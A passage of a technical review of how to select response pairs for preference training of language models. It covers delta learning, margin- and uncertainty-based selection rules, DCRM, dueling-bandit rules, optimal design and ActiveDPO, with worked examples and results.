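| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The same preferred responses hurt both models when they imitated them and helped slightly when DPO contrasted them with worse ones.

Another experiment used the 8B model's own answers as the preferred responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the preferences instead lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2, and fine-tuning the 8B model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain from DPO is small, but the setting is closer to on-policy annotation because none of the preferred answers came from a stronger model.

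### Matching Tülu 3

The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training a model after pretraining. The recipe's preference data cover 271,000 prompts. Strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, wrote the responses, and GPT-4o scored them for about $10,000. The recipe pairs the highest-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the responses. A small model wrote all the preferred answers, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better and had no annotator compare the two. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

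| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winner | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original Tülu 3 dataset, although GPT-4o rated its preferred responses lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Better preferred responses therefore don't explain the result. The 1.5B model averaged 45.8 on these benchmarks, far below the starting model. Yet training the starting model on pairs of the 1.5B model's responses and still weaker ones gave a gain of 2.1 points.

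### How large the gap needs to be

To study the size of the gap, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the preferred response. They had GPT-4o score 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5 and defined the gap as the difference between the two models' average scores.

Models trained on pairs with wider quality gaps performed better, up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which performance levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fit the same trend. When the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, the gain was smaller than expected from the gap alone, probably because that model is so much weaker than the starting model. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the starting model's own, improving them further added little.

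Two datasets that paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the starting model worse. During training on these pairs, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because the model learns to avoid good behaviour.

These gaps are averages for pairs of models. Within a dataset, two paired responses can differ much more in quality, or the smaller model's response can be the better one. The analysis is therefore better evidence about which models to pair than about which two responses to take from one prompt's pool. Still, the plateau suggests that a developer needs a clear gap but not necessarily the widest.

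### Why weak pairs can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. A student with weights θ₀ sorts points into two classes, which the weights θ* would sort perfectly. Two teachers, θ_w and θ_l, label the same points, and θ_w is more accurate. Training raises the probability that the student gives θ_w's label and lowers the probability of θ_l's.

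If the points follow a standard normal distribution, the average update moves the student in this direction:

θ_w/‖θ_w‖ − θ_l/‖θ_l‖

Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and θ*. A larger α means higher accuracy. The update's component along θ* is proportional to α_w − α_l, so it is positive whenever teacher θ_w is more accurate than teacher θ_l, even if both are less accurate than the student. Points on which the teachers agree don't affect the update.

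The update also contains the teachers' errors. For short enough training, the student improves if

(α_w − α_l)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · e

where e measures how closely the errors in the update line up with the student's own. Unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so e is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training for too long can still let the teachers' errors build up.

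The left-hand side grows with the gap between the teachers, which supports choosing pairs with wide gaps. But this simple model has no plateau like the one Geng and colleagues found with language models, so a developer can't use it to decide how wide a gap is enough.

### What an annotator adds

The delta learning recipe uses no preference labels from annotators, so it is evidence about which pairs make good training data, but only indirect evidence about which unlabelled pairs to send to an annotator. It could even be an argument against annotation, because a developer who can guess the better response from the sizes of the models might not need to pay for a label.

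On the best Qwen dataset, GPT-4o agreed with the guess based on model size 80.5% of the time. Using GPT-4o's choices as the labels instead lowered the average score from 63.4 to 62.9, although it raised scores on some benchmarks. For example, the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose from 57.7 to 62.4.

Labels should be more valuable when all the candidates come from a single policy, because the developer then can't assume that a larger model's answer is better. The developer has to predict the winner from scores, and the predictions may be poor. Geng and colleagues found that training on reversed pairs made models worse, so a label that catches a reversed pair could prevent harm to the model.

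Melikidze and colleagues give two more reasons to annotate pairs with a wide quality gap. They argue that fixed pairs of models from one family limit a developer to the subjects those models know well, and that annotators' preferences are less noisy when one answer is much better than the other. If the forecast of 0.95 is right, a label on A and D would add little information, but the pair could still be good training data because the policy learns from the contents of both answers.

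### Double Reverse Thompson Sampling

Melikidze and colleagues turned the contrast argument into two selection rules. Both score responses with a separate reward model, which the researchers retrain as labels come in. The margin between two responses' scores therefore estimates the gap in their quality. Muldrew and colleagues use the policy's implicit rewards instead, so their margin measures how strongly preference training has moved the policy towards one response over the other.

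One rule adapts Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options of uncertain value. Thompson sampling draws a random plausible value for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. An uncertain option sometimes gets a high draw, so it has a chance of being tried even if its average estimate is low. An existing method for comparisons, Double Thompson Sampling, does this twice to find two strong candidates. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling looks for one strong candidate and one weak one:

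1. For each response, draw a score uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, and take the response with the highest draw.
2. Draw a new set of scores in the same way, and take the response with the lowest draw.
3. If both steps give the same response, repeat the second step. After a set number of failed attempts, take a random other response.

In the example, the first step picks A about 78% of the time and B about 22%. It never picks C, because C's upper bound of 1.7 is no higher than A's lower bound. The second step nearly always picks D, since C comes out lowest in only about one draw in 400. The rule sends A and D to the annotator about 78% of the time and B and D about 22%. Over many similar prompts, a developer would get more varied pairs with this rule than by always choosing the responses with the highest and lowest estimates.

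### DeltaUCB

The other rule, DeltaUCB, involves no random draws. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The rule picks the ordered pair with the highest plausible probability that the first response beats the second:

maximise σ(upper(y₁) − lower(y₂))

Because σ always rises with its input, this amounts to maximising the optimistic gap, upper(y₁) − lower(y₂). The pair that does so is usually the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound. If a single response has both, the developer needs to compare the next-best combinations.

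The optimistic gap for A over D is 2.3 − (−1.4) = 3.7, which gives a probability of 0.98. The next largest gaps are 3.5 for B over D, 3.1 for C over D and 3.0 for A over C. DeltaUCB therefore picks A and D, as the plain largest-margin rule does.

The choice changes if the bounds lie two standard deviations from each estimate instead of one. C's bounds then run from −1.9 to 2.9, giving it both the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound. The optimistic gap is 4.7 for C over D, 4.5 for A over C and 4.4 for A over D. DeltaUCB therefore picks C and D, although their predicted margin is half that of A and D. With wide bounds, the rule can choose a pair because its gap is uncertain rather than because it is probably large. The width of the bounds thus affects how far DeltaUCB favours contrast over uncertainty.

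Both rules did much better than random pairs in Melikidze and colleagues' main DPO test, though the advantage depends on the response pool and the training method. As labels accumulate and the standard deviations shrink, both rules come closer to pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. That pairing can backfire when the pool is large.

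## The case for a moderate gap

A reward model makes it easy to train a policy on the best and worst of its own responses, and developers often sample five per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling more responses stopped helping and often made the trained policy worse, even though the best response improves and its contrast with the worst widens as the pool grows.

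They trained four models with DPO: Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in a version they had fine-tuned and in the developer's own instruct version. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. As the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses per prompt, the results for their own Llama version fluctuated, while the Llama instruct version and their own Mistral version got worse. The Mistral instruct version improved slightly and then declined.

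### How the extremes move

Xiao and colleagues approximate the scores of the responses to one prompt by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In a large pool of n responses, the expected extremes are roughly

highest ≈ μ + σ√(2 log n) and lowest ≈ μ − σ√(2 log n)

The extremes move outwards as n grows, but increasingly slowly. The formula overstates the distance for small pools, so the table uses the exact expectation for a normal distribution. The win rates are for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. The model's win rate was 23.75% before training.

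| Responses per prompt | Expected gap between best and worst | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3σ | 45.23 |
| 20 | 3.7σ | 46.88 |
| 60 | 4.6σ | 42.98 |
| 400 | 5.9σ | 42.01 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. In a comparison of six kinds of pair, the best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. Xiao and colleagues also argue that a very wide score gap saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. This argument is weaker because it treats the reward model's scores as inputs to the DPO loss, which depends only on implicit rewards that all start at zero.

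### A less extreme rejected response

The researchers sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 policies from each of the four models. Pairing the response at μ + 2σ with the one at μ − 2σ worked best in most cases. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pair gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of five responses. Pairs with narrow gaps did badly, with a win rate of 34.63% for μ + 2σ over μ + σ.

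They repeated part of the test on the same model with 400 responses per prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate with the highest-scoring response chosen (%) | Win rate with the μ + 2σ response chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

These results are better evidence against using the very worst response than against wide gaps. If the scores are normally distributed, pairing the highest-scoring response with one at μ − 2σ gives the same expected gap, about 5σ, as pairing one at μ + 2σ with the lowest. Yet the win rates differ by almost 10 points. In a normal pool of 400, only about nine responses lie below μ − 2σ, so replacing the worst response with roughly the tenth-worst was enough to recover the lost win rate. The policy may learn little from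 avoiding the worst of several hundred responses because that response is so obviously broken.

The table doesn't show that μ − 2σ is best either. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. When the highest-scoring response was the chosen one, rejected responses scoring anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend pairing the highest-scoring of all n responses with the lowest-scoring of five chosen at random. They describe the lowest of five as a proxy for μ − 2σ, although if scores are normally distributed, it lies only 1.16σ below the mean on average. With this rule, all four models improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped slightly between 100 and 200. With Skywork instead of ArmoRM as the reward model, performance also rose with pool size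 and then levelled off.

### Missing comparisons between middling responses

Best-against-worst pairing also produces almost no comparisons between middling responses when many responses are sampled. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse this problem for reward models in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. The best of five responses comes from the top quarter of the policy's output 76% of the time, and the best of thirty does so more than 99.9% of the time.

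At the same time, a larger pool makes the preferences in the data more extreme. Let F be the share of the policy's output that scores no higher than a given response. Pukdee and colleagues derive the reward that a model would learn from unlimited data if the best and worst responses came from independent pools. When each single response is rare, their formula comes to

learned reward ≈ (N − 1) · log(F/(1 − F)) + a constant for the prompt

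For responses at the 60th and 50th percentiles, the learned margin would be 1.6 with N = 5 and 11.8 with N = 30. Larger margins make the order of two responses easier to learn from few labels, but a limited training set would contain few pairs like this one. In practice the best and worst responses come from the same pool rather than independent ones, but Pukdee and colleagues prove that the result approaches the independent case as N grows.

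They therefore recommend large pools when labels are scarce, and smaller ones when labels are plentiful or responses are expensive to generate. This fits the decline Xiao and colleagues found, because they had plenty of labels from a reward model. With only a few hundred labels, best-against-worst pairing might remain useful in larger pools.

### The margin relative to the total difference

Two responses can differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, and a model trained on them can learn those differences. In a pilot study reported in *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on pairs in which the preferred response always came from Gemma 2 9B and the rejected one from Mistral 7B. Emojis and formatting marks were more common in the preferred responses. The trained model used more emojis, and its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43% to 8.99%, although its length-corrected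 win rate rose slightly.

Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) scores a pair by its reward margin relative to the total difference between the responses:

DCRM = (σ(r_Δ) − 0.5) / (e_Δ + p_Δ + 1)

Here σ is the logistic function, and r_Δ is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. The edit distance e_Δ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The term p_Δ is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two responses under the reference model. The 1 keeps the denominator above zero.

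In the invented example, the pairs A over C and C over D both have a margin of 1.5. Suppose the prompt is "How do I boil an egg?" A and C are almost identical, but C has the wrong boiling time. D has one more mistake than C and adds a greeting, headings and a row of emojis. The distances might then be as follows.

| Pair | Reward margin | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
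| A over C | 1.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.0102 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 300 | 60 | 0.0009 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 310 | 70 | 0.0012 |

The largest-margin rule picks A and D, while DCRM scores A and C more than eight times as high. A policy trained to prefer A over C has little to learn except the right cooking time, but one trained to prefer C over D could fit the label by dropping the emojis.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. ArmoRM's average margins in this study were about 0.01 to 0.04, where the numerator is close to a quarter of the margin. At margins of 3 or more, the numerator is near its limit of 0.5, so the ranking depends almost entirely on distance.

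### Results of Best of N² pairing

Huang and Goyal's selection procedure, Best of N² pairing, computes the DCRM of every possible pair in a pool and keeps the pair with the highest score. They sampled five responses from each source model for each of the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained three small models with DPO. In the pools with two sources, the two responses in a pair had to come from different models. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in per cent.

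| Trained model (win rate before training) | Source of the responses | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (12.57) | The model itself | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 16.20 | 16.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (14.15) | The model itself | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | 21.72 | 24.53 |
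| Gemma 2B (16.07) | The model itself | 27.03 | 28.08 |
| Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 22.96 | 26.71 |
| Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 24.41 | 26.14 |

DCRM did better in all nine comparisons, though some differences were tiny. It reduced the margin fairly little. When Llama 3.2 1B supplied its own responses, the average margin fell by 15%, while the average log-probability difference fell by almost half.

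The margin is still the most important part of the formula. When Huang and Goyal removed it and chose the closest pair for Llama 2 7B, the win rate dropped from 22.41% to 14.81%. Removing the edit distance raised the win rate to 24.04% but lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. Across their datasets, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the margin alone. The correlation was only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations.

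A later study on programming casts doubt on the log-probability term. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o. They then used DPO with other correct GPT-4o programs as the preferred responses and programs that failed at least one test as the rejected ones. For a 14-billion-parameter model, they picked rejected programs from a fixed set of candidates by likelihood under the reference model. Less likely programs gave better results for every source of candidates. When the candidates came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the trained model solved 63.14% of test problems after training on the less likely programs and 61.88% after training on the more likely ones.

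The reference model had just learned to imitate GPT-4o, so a less likely rejected program probably meant a larger log-probability difference, which DCRM penalises. The penalty may matter less where tests decide which response is right. But Cai and colleagues also found that rejected responses can be too distant to be useful, since gibberish of the same length as the rejected programs added little beyond further training on the correct answers.

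### Score gaps and absolute quality

The gap between two responses and the quality of the preferred one can both affect training, and they often change together. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score eight responses per prompt from 0 to 9. Four responses came from the starting model and four from other models. Each DPO run used 30,000 pairs, and they averaged the results over several benchmarks.

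Pairs with a score gap of 2 or 3 points beat pairs with a gap of 1 point by 1.29 on average, and beat pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. In a second comparison that controlled the distribution of gaps, pairs whose preferred response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35.

The second result fits an argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that DPO has no direct signal to make excellent responses more likely if the training pairs don't contain any. In the delta learning results, weak pairs could still improve a stronger model, but the gain shrank when the preferred responses were much worse than the model's own. The Tülu model's responses averaged 6.69 here, so a preferred response that scored 6 or less was worse than its typical answer.

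Neither He and colleagues' test nor any other experiment can vary the gap alone, because for a given preferred response, a wider gap always means a worse rejected response. The wide-gap pairs in their test may also have come disproportionately from a few weak models. One model in the pool, Phi-3 Mini, averaged only 3.59, and a policy trained on these pairs could learn to avoid its style instead of its mistakes.

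The source of the responses also mattered. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from another model beat pairs from other models only by 1.38, and pairs from the starting model only by 2.56. Mixing sources worked only when either model's response could be the preferred one. Such pairs averaged 29.39 on three benchmarks, compared with 23.37 when the starting model's response was always preferred and 15.88 when it was always rejected.

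When He and colleagues applied their recommendations one after another to a set of 14,000 pairs, moderate gaps raised the average by only 0.45 points. Requiring high absolute scores then added 1.36 points, and mixing the sources added 0.65. These gains may depend on the order of the steps, but they suggest that a developer should look for a good preferred response before adjusting the gap. Moderate gaps, high scores and mixed sources again performed best with a second AI annotator.

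### How wide a moderate gap is

The best gap differs between studies. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the best pairs were usually 4 standard deviations apart. In another study, He and colleagues counted prompts with a score variance of up to 1.5 as low-variance, a standard deviation of at most 1.22 points. At that upper limit, a gap of 4 points is only 3.3 standard deviations, smaller than Xiao and colleagues' best gap, yet it falls in He and colleagues' worst group.

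*ξ-DPO* (2026) runs into the same problem with a training method that gives less weight to pairs beyond a chosen margin. Datasets with small reward gaps needed quite different settings from those with large gaps, so no single margin worked for all of them. Developers should therefore expect to set the gap separately for each reward model and response pool.

Whether to prefer a moderate gap to the largest one hardly matters for small pools. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of eight responses from one policy are 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 4.1 for thirty responses. The decline in Llama 3 8B Instruct appeared somewhere between 20 and 60 responses per prompt.

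### Choosing a moderate gap before labelling

All three selection methods score the whole pool first, which defeats the purpose of selection if people have to give the scores. The experiments also used those scores to decide which response in each pair won, so they show which pairs make good training data once reliable scores exist.

A developer with only rough predicted scores can still apply the same ideas and let the annotator decide the winner, but the predicted gap needs to be wider than the true gap the developer wants. Suppose that predicted scores and true quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. A predicted gap of 4 standard deviations then corresponds to an average true gap of 2, and the predicted winner is better about 95% of the time. For a predicted gap of 1, the true gap averages 0.5 and the predicted winner is better only 66% of the time. *What Does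 Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise notes that moderate errors in estimated scores rarely reverse the order of well-separated responses.

In this example, even the predicted best and worst of 200 responses would have an average true gap of only about 2.7 standard deviations. Rough scores therefore make extreme pairs less of a problem, as long as the scoring errors are random. A reward model that overrates long answers, for example, will rank too many of them near the top. An easy precaution is to adapt Xiao and colleagues' rule and send the annotator the predicted best response and the predicted worst of five random ones.

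The distance measures in DCRM require no labels, and edit distance requires no model either. A developer can therefore score pairs before annotation by dividing the absolute predicted margin by the edit distance plus 1. Using known reward scores, Huang and Goyal found that leaving out the log-probability term lowered the win rate only slightly. For Llama 2 7B trained on Mistral responses, the win rate was 16.86% without the term, 17.42% with the full formula, and 15.49% with the largest-margin pairs. If the predicted margins are mostly noise, however, dividing by distance will tend to select near-duplicates, and the policy will learn very little from their labels.

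## The case for pairs whose scores are most uncertain

A model may forecast 0.50 because it has learned that two responses are about equally good, or because it has learned too little about them to predict which is better. The predicted margin is zero in both cases, so a rule based only on the margin, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, can't distinguish them.

Suppose every predictor in an ensemble gives the first response in a pair a 0.50 chance of winning. For a second pair, half the predictors put the chance at 0.95 and half at 0.05, so the average is also 0.50. The developer can't predict either label better than chance. But a label on the second pair shows which half of the predictors is probably right, and removes about 0.71 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about that. A label on the first pair doesn't favour any predictor, because they all made the same forecast. A developer who wants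 more accurate scores should therefore pay to label the second pair.

### Measuring doubt with an ensemble

Melikidze and colleagues retrain only the 20 small heads of their ensemble after every batch of labels, because retraining 20 full reward models would be slow. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, taken from the last token, and every head converts that vector into a score. The mean of the scores serves as the estimate, and their standard deviation as the model uncertainty.

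After each batch, the researchers train the heads on a sample of all the labels collected so far. Each head k has weights φₖ and minimises the average of

−log σ(rₖ(y_w) − rₖ(y_l)) + γ·(rₖ(y_w) + rₖ(y_l))² + ζ·‖φₖ − φ̃ₖ‖²

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalises the sum of the two scores to keep the heads on a common zero point. A head can score the winner 3 and the loser −3 without penalty, but not 7.0 and 6.8. The third penalises distance from the head's random starting weights φ̃ₖ, which stops the heads from all reaching the same solution.

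Separate error bars for two responses can exaggerate the doubt about which is better. In the invented example, A and B have estimated scores of 2.0 and 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. This could happen if half the heads scored them 2.3 and 2.1 and the other half 1.7 and 1.5. Every head would then score A 0.2 higher than B, so the pair would be a known near tie, even though the separate bounds allow a margin anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. A developer can avoid this by computing the margin within each head and taking the standard deviation of those margins. Melikidze and colleagues combine the separate bounds, and the calculations below do the same.

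### Three rules from dueling bandits

Several rules for choosing uncertain pairs come from research on dueling bandits. In the original bandit problem, a gambler tries to learn which of several slot machines ("bandits") pays best. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (2021) describes the dueling version, in which a learner repeatedly picks two items and observes only which one wins a noisy comparison. In the contextual version, the learner first receives a context, which in preference annotation is the prompt.

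Melikidze and colleagues adapted three dueling bandit rules to choose from their pools of 30 responses. InfoMax, which they take from a 2021 paper by Saha, picks the pair with the widest range of preference probability:

maximise σ(upper(y₁) − lower(y₂)) − σ(lower(y₁) − upper(y₂))

The table applies this to the invented example, with bounds one standard deviation from each estimate.

| Pair | Width of the margin's range | Width of the probability's range |
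|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.2 | 0.29 |
| A and C | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| A and D | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| B and C | 3.0 | 0.49 |
| B and D | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| C and D | 3.2 | 0.48 |

InfoMax picks B and C. The predicted margin affects this choice, although Melikidze and colleagues describe the rule as ignoring predicted quality. C and D have the widest range on the margin scale, but B and C have a wider range on the probability scale because their predicted margin is smaller and the logistic curve is steepest near zero.

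Melikidze and colleagues adapted Double Reverse Thompson Sampling from Double Thompson Sampling, a rule in a 2016 paper by Wu and Liu. The original rule takes the response with the highest draw both times. If both draws give the same response, it repeats the second draw, with the same random fallback as the reversed rule. In the example, only A and B can have the highest draw, so the original rule almost always picks that pair.

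MaxMinLCB, which Pásztor and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares responses by the lowest plausible probability that one beats another, called the lower confidence bound (LCB). For y₁ against y₂, this bound is σ(lower(y₁) − upper(y₂)). A response's worst case is its lowest bound against any opponent. The rule picks the response with the highest worst case and pairs it with the opponent from that worst case. A's worst case is 0.40, against B. The worst cases for B, C and D are 0.31, 0.05 and 0.02, all against A, so the rule picks A and B.

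These choices depend on how wide the developer makes the bounds:

| Rule | Bounds of one standard deviation | Bounds of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | B and C | C and D |
| Double Thompson Sampling | A and B | A and B 57% of the time, otherwise C with A or B |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B | A and C |

InfoMax picks a pair that includes C in both cases. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB choose C only with the wider bounds, which make it plausible that C is the best of the four.

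### Why bandit rules look for good responses

According to Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax has a bound on the number of comparisons needed to identify the best item. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB have no-regret guarantees. Regret is the quality a learner loses by choosing items worse than the best one, and a no-regret guarantee means that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

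Minimizing regret is a sensible aim for a website that learns by showing visitors two recommendations, since a poor recommendation leaves the visitor worse off. In preference annotation, developers use the responses only as training data, so they lose nothing by showing an annotator a bad one. A no-regret rule still has to avoid bad responses, so as it learns, it increasingly compares strong responses with each other and may never collect an example of what the policy should avoid.

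All three rules did worse than choosing pairs at random in Melikidze and colleagues' main DPO test. This is evidence against using these rules to select pairs for DPO training, but two of them were not designed to find the most uncertain pairs.

### Optimal design

Optimal design is an older approach from statistics, with foundational work from 1960. It treats annotation as an experiment and selects the measurements that would give the most precise estimates of the unknown quantities. The theory is simplest when the score of a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as its accuracy and politeness. Let θ be the unknown weights and z the difference between the features of two responses. The margin is then zᵀθ, the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight.

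The Fisher information matrix measures how much a set of labelled pairs z₁, z₂, … reveals about θ:

H = Σ σ′(zᵢᵀθ) · zᵢzᵢᵀ, where σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m))

Each pair adds information about the features on which its two responses differ. The factor σ′ is 0.25 for a tie and only 0.045 for a margin of 3, because the label on a one-sided pair is easy to predict. The uncertainty about the margin of any pair z, labelled or not, is roughly proportional to

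width(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

Suppose a developer has labelled 100 near ties that differ by one unit of accuracy and four that differ by one unit of politeness. The entries in H are then 25 for accuracy and 1 for politeness. The standard deviation of the estimated weight is 1/√25 = 0.2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness. A width-based rule would choose a pair that differs in politeness, even if a pair that differs in accuracy has a smaller predicted margin.

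The two most common criteria are D-optimality and G-optimality:

D-optimal: choose pairs that maximise det H

G-optimal: choose pairs that minimise the largest zᵀH⁻¹z over all pairs in the pool

The determinant, det H, measures the overall information. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a larger determinant means a smaller confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible values for θ. D-optimality shrinks this whole region, while G-optimality reduces the uncertainty about the pair with the least certain margin. In the example, another accuracy label would raise the determinant from 25 to 25.25, and another politeness label would raise it from 25 to 31.25.

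Finding the best whole set of pairs is hard, so developers usually add one pair at a time. A new pair z multiplies the determinant by

1 + σ′(zᵀθ) · width(z)²

The greedy D-optimal rule picks pairs with wide intervals and, between two pairs of equal width, takes the one with the smaller margin. The APO rule, from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, picks the pair with the widest interval and leaves out the factor σ′ for the new pair.

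Some designs drop σ′ and use H = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, which lets the developer plan every comparison before collecting any labels. *Dual Active Learning* argues that these designs aren't guaranteed to be optimal, because they replace the preference model with a linear approximation. Its method keeps σ′ and also chooses which annotator should judge each pair, since an expert's label may be more informative than a novice's.

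### Optimal design for DPO

A language model has no short list of known features, so in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025) linearise the DPO objective at the policy's last layer. They treat the output of the earlier layers as fixed features, which lets them compute a D-optimal design as if the model were linear. A developer can use the method to choose new pairs for annotation or to pick the most informative part of an existing dataset.

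Kveton and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimated margins shrink as labels accumulate. But ordinary DPO training also changes the rest of the policy, including its features. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows why this complicates the theory. A policy is log-linear if its log probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising term. For such a policy, the DPO loss is strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and its curvature directly limits the error of the trained policy. For other policies, the curvature contains an extra term that is harder to bound, and the loss can have several minima.

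### ActiveDPO's gradient criterion

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, replace the fixed features with gradients. The gradient of a response's implicit reward shows how much the reward would change if one adjusted each of the policy's weights slightly. For two responses, let

g = ∇r̂(x, y₁) − ∇r̂(x, y₂)

A DPO update on the pair moves the policy's weights along g, in one direction if y₁ wins and in the opposite direction if y₂ wins. ActiveDPO picks the pair that maximises

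√(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V = Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ over the pairs already chosen

The criterion has the same form as the width in optimal design. It is large if training on the pair would change the policy in a way that earlier pairs have not. The formal version adds a multiple of the identity matrix to V, because V alone has no inverse until the developer has chosen thousands of pairs. V also leaves out the factor σ′, so an earlier pair counts equally whether its label was easy or hard to predict.

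This differs from Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which uses the size of the margin. A label would change the policy little if it has already learned a large margin correctly, but might change it a lot if the margin is near zero and the two responses have very different gradients.

Lin and colleagues support the criterion with a bound on the error of the predicted margin:

|predicted margin − true gap| ≤ ν · √(gᵀV⁻¹g) + ε

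Here ν and ε come from the theory, and the bound holds with high probability. It builds on *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which extended dueling bandit methods from linear reward functions to neural networks. That paper's selection rule first takes the response with the highest estimate and then searches for a second, so in a pool of 30 it compares only 29 pairs instead of all 435.

The bound assumes a very wide, fully connected network, a bounded true reward and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Language models are transformers, which have a different structure. Lin and colleagues point to evidence that the result should carry over to transformers but acknowledge that part of the proof is missing. The bound motivates the rule, but no one has shown that it holds for the models they trained.

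### Making the gradients manageable

A full gradient has one entry for each model weight, which means billions of entries per response. Lin and colleagues therefore use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. LoRA gradients are still 1% to 2% of the size of the full model, so the researchers compress them to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves the angles and lengths that the criterion depends on. In their tests, using fewer dimensions gave worse results, and using more gave no improvement.

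They select pairs in batches, recomputing the gradients and retraining the policy only between batches. Within a batch, they update V after each choice. Otherwise, a batch of 50 could contain 50 versions of the same informative comparison.

They also scale each gradient to length 1, because the length of a response affects the size of its gradient. They contradict themselves about the direction of this effect, writing in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour short responses, and in another that longer responses have larger gradients, so it would favour long ones. Scaling improved the results on long-form questions, where response lengths vary, but made little difference on summaries. The scaled rule they tested also differs slightly from the one in the bound.

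Computing the gradients requires a forward and a backward pass through the model for each candidate, whereas computing a margin requires only forward passes. Lin and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because human labels cost far more. This argument is plausible for expert annotation, but less so when the annotator is a small reward model.

### How ActiveDPO performed

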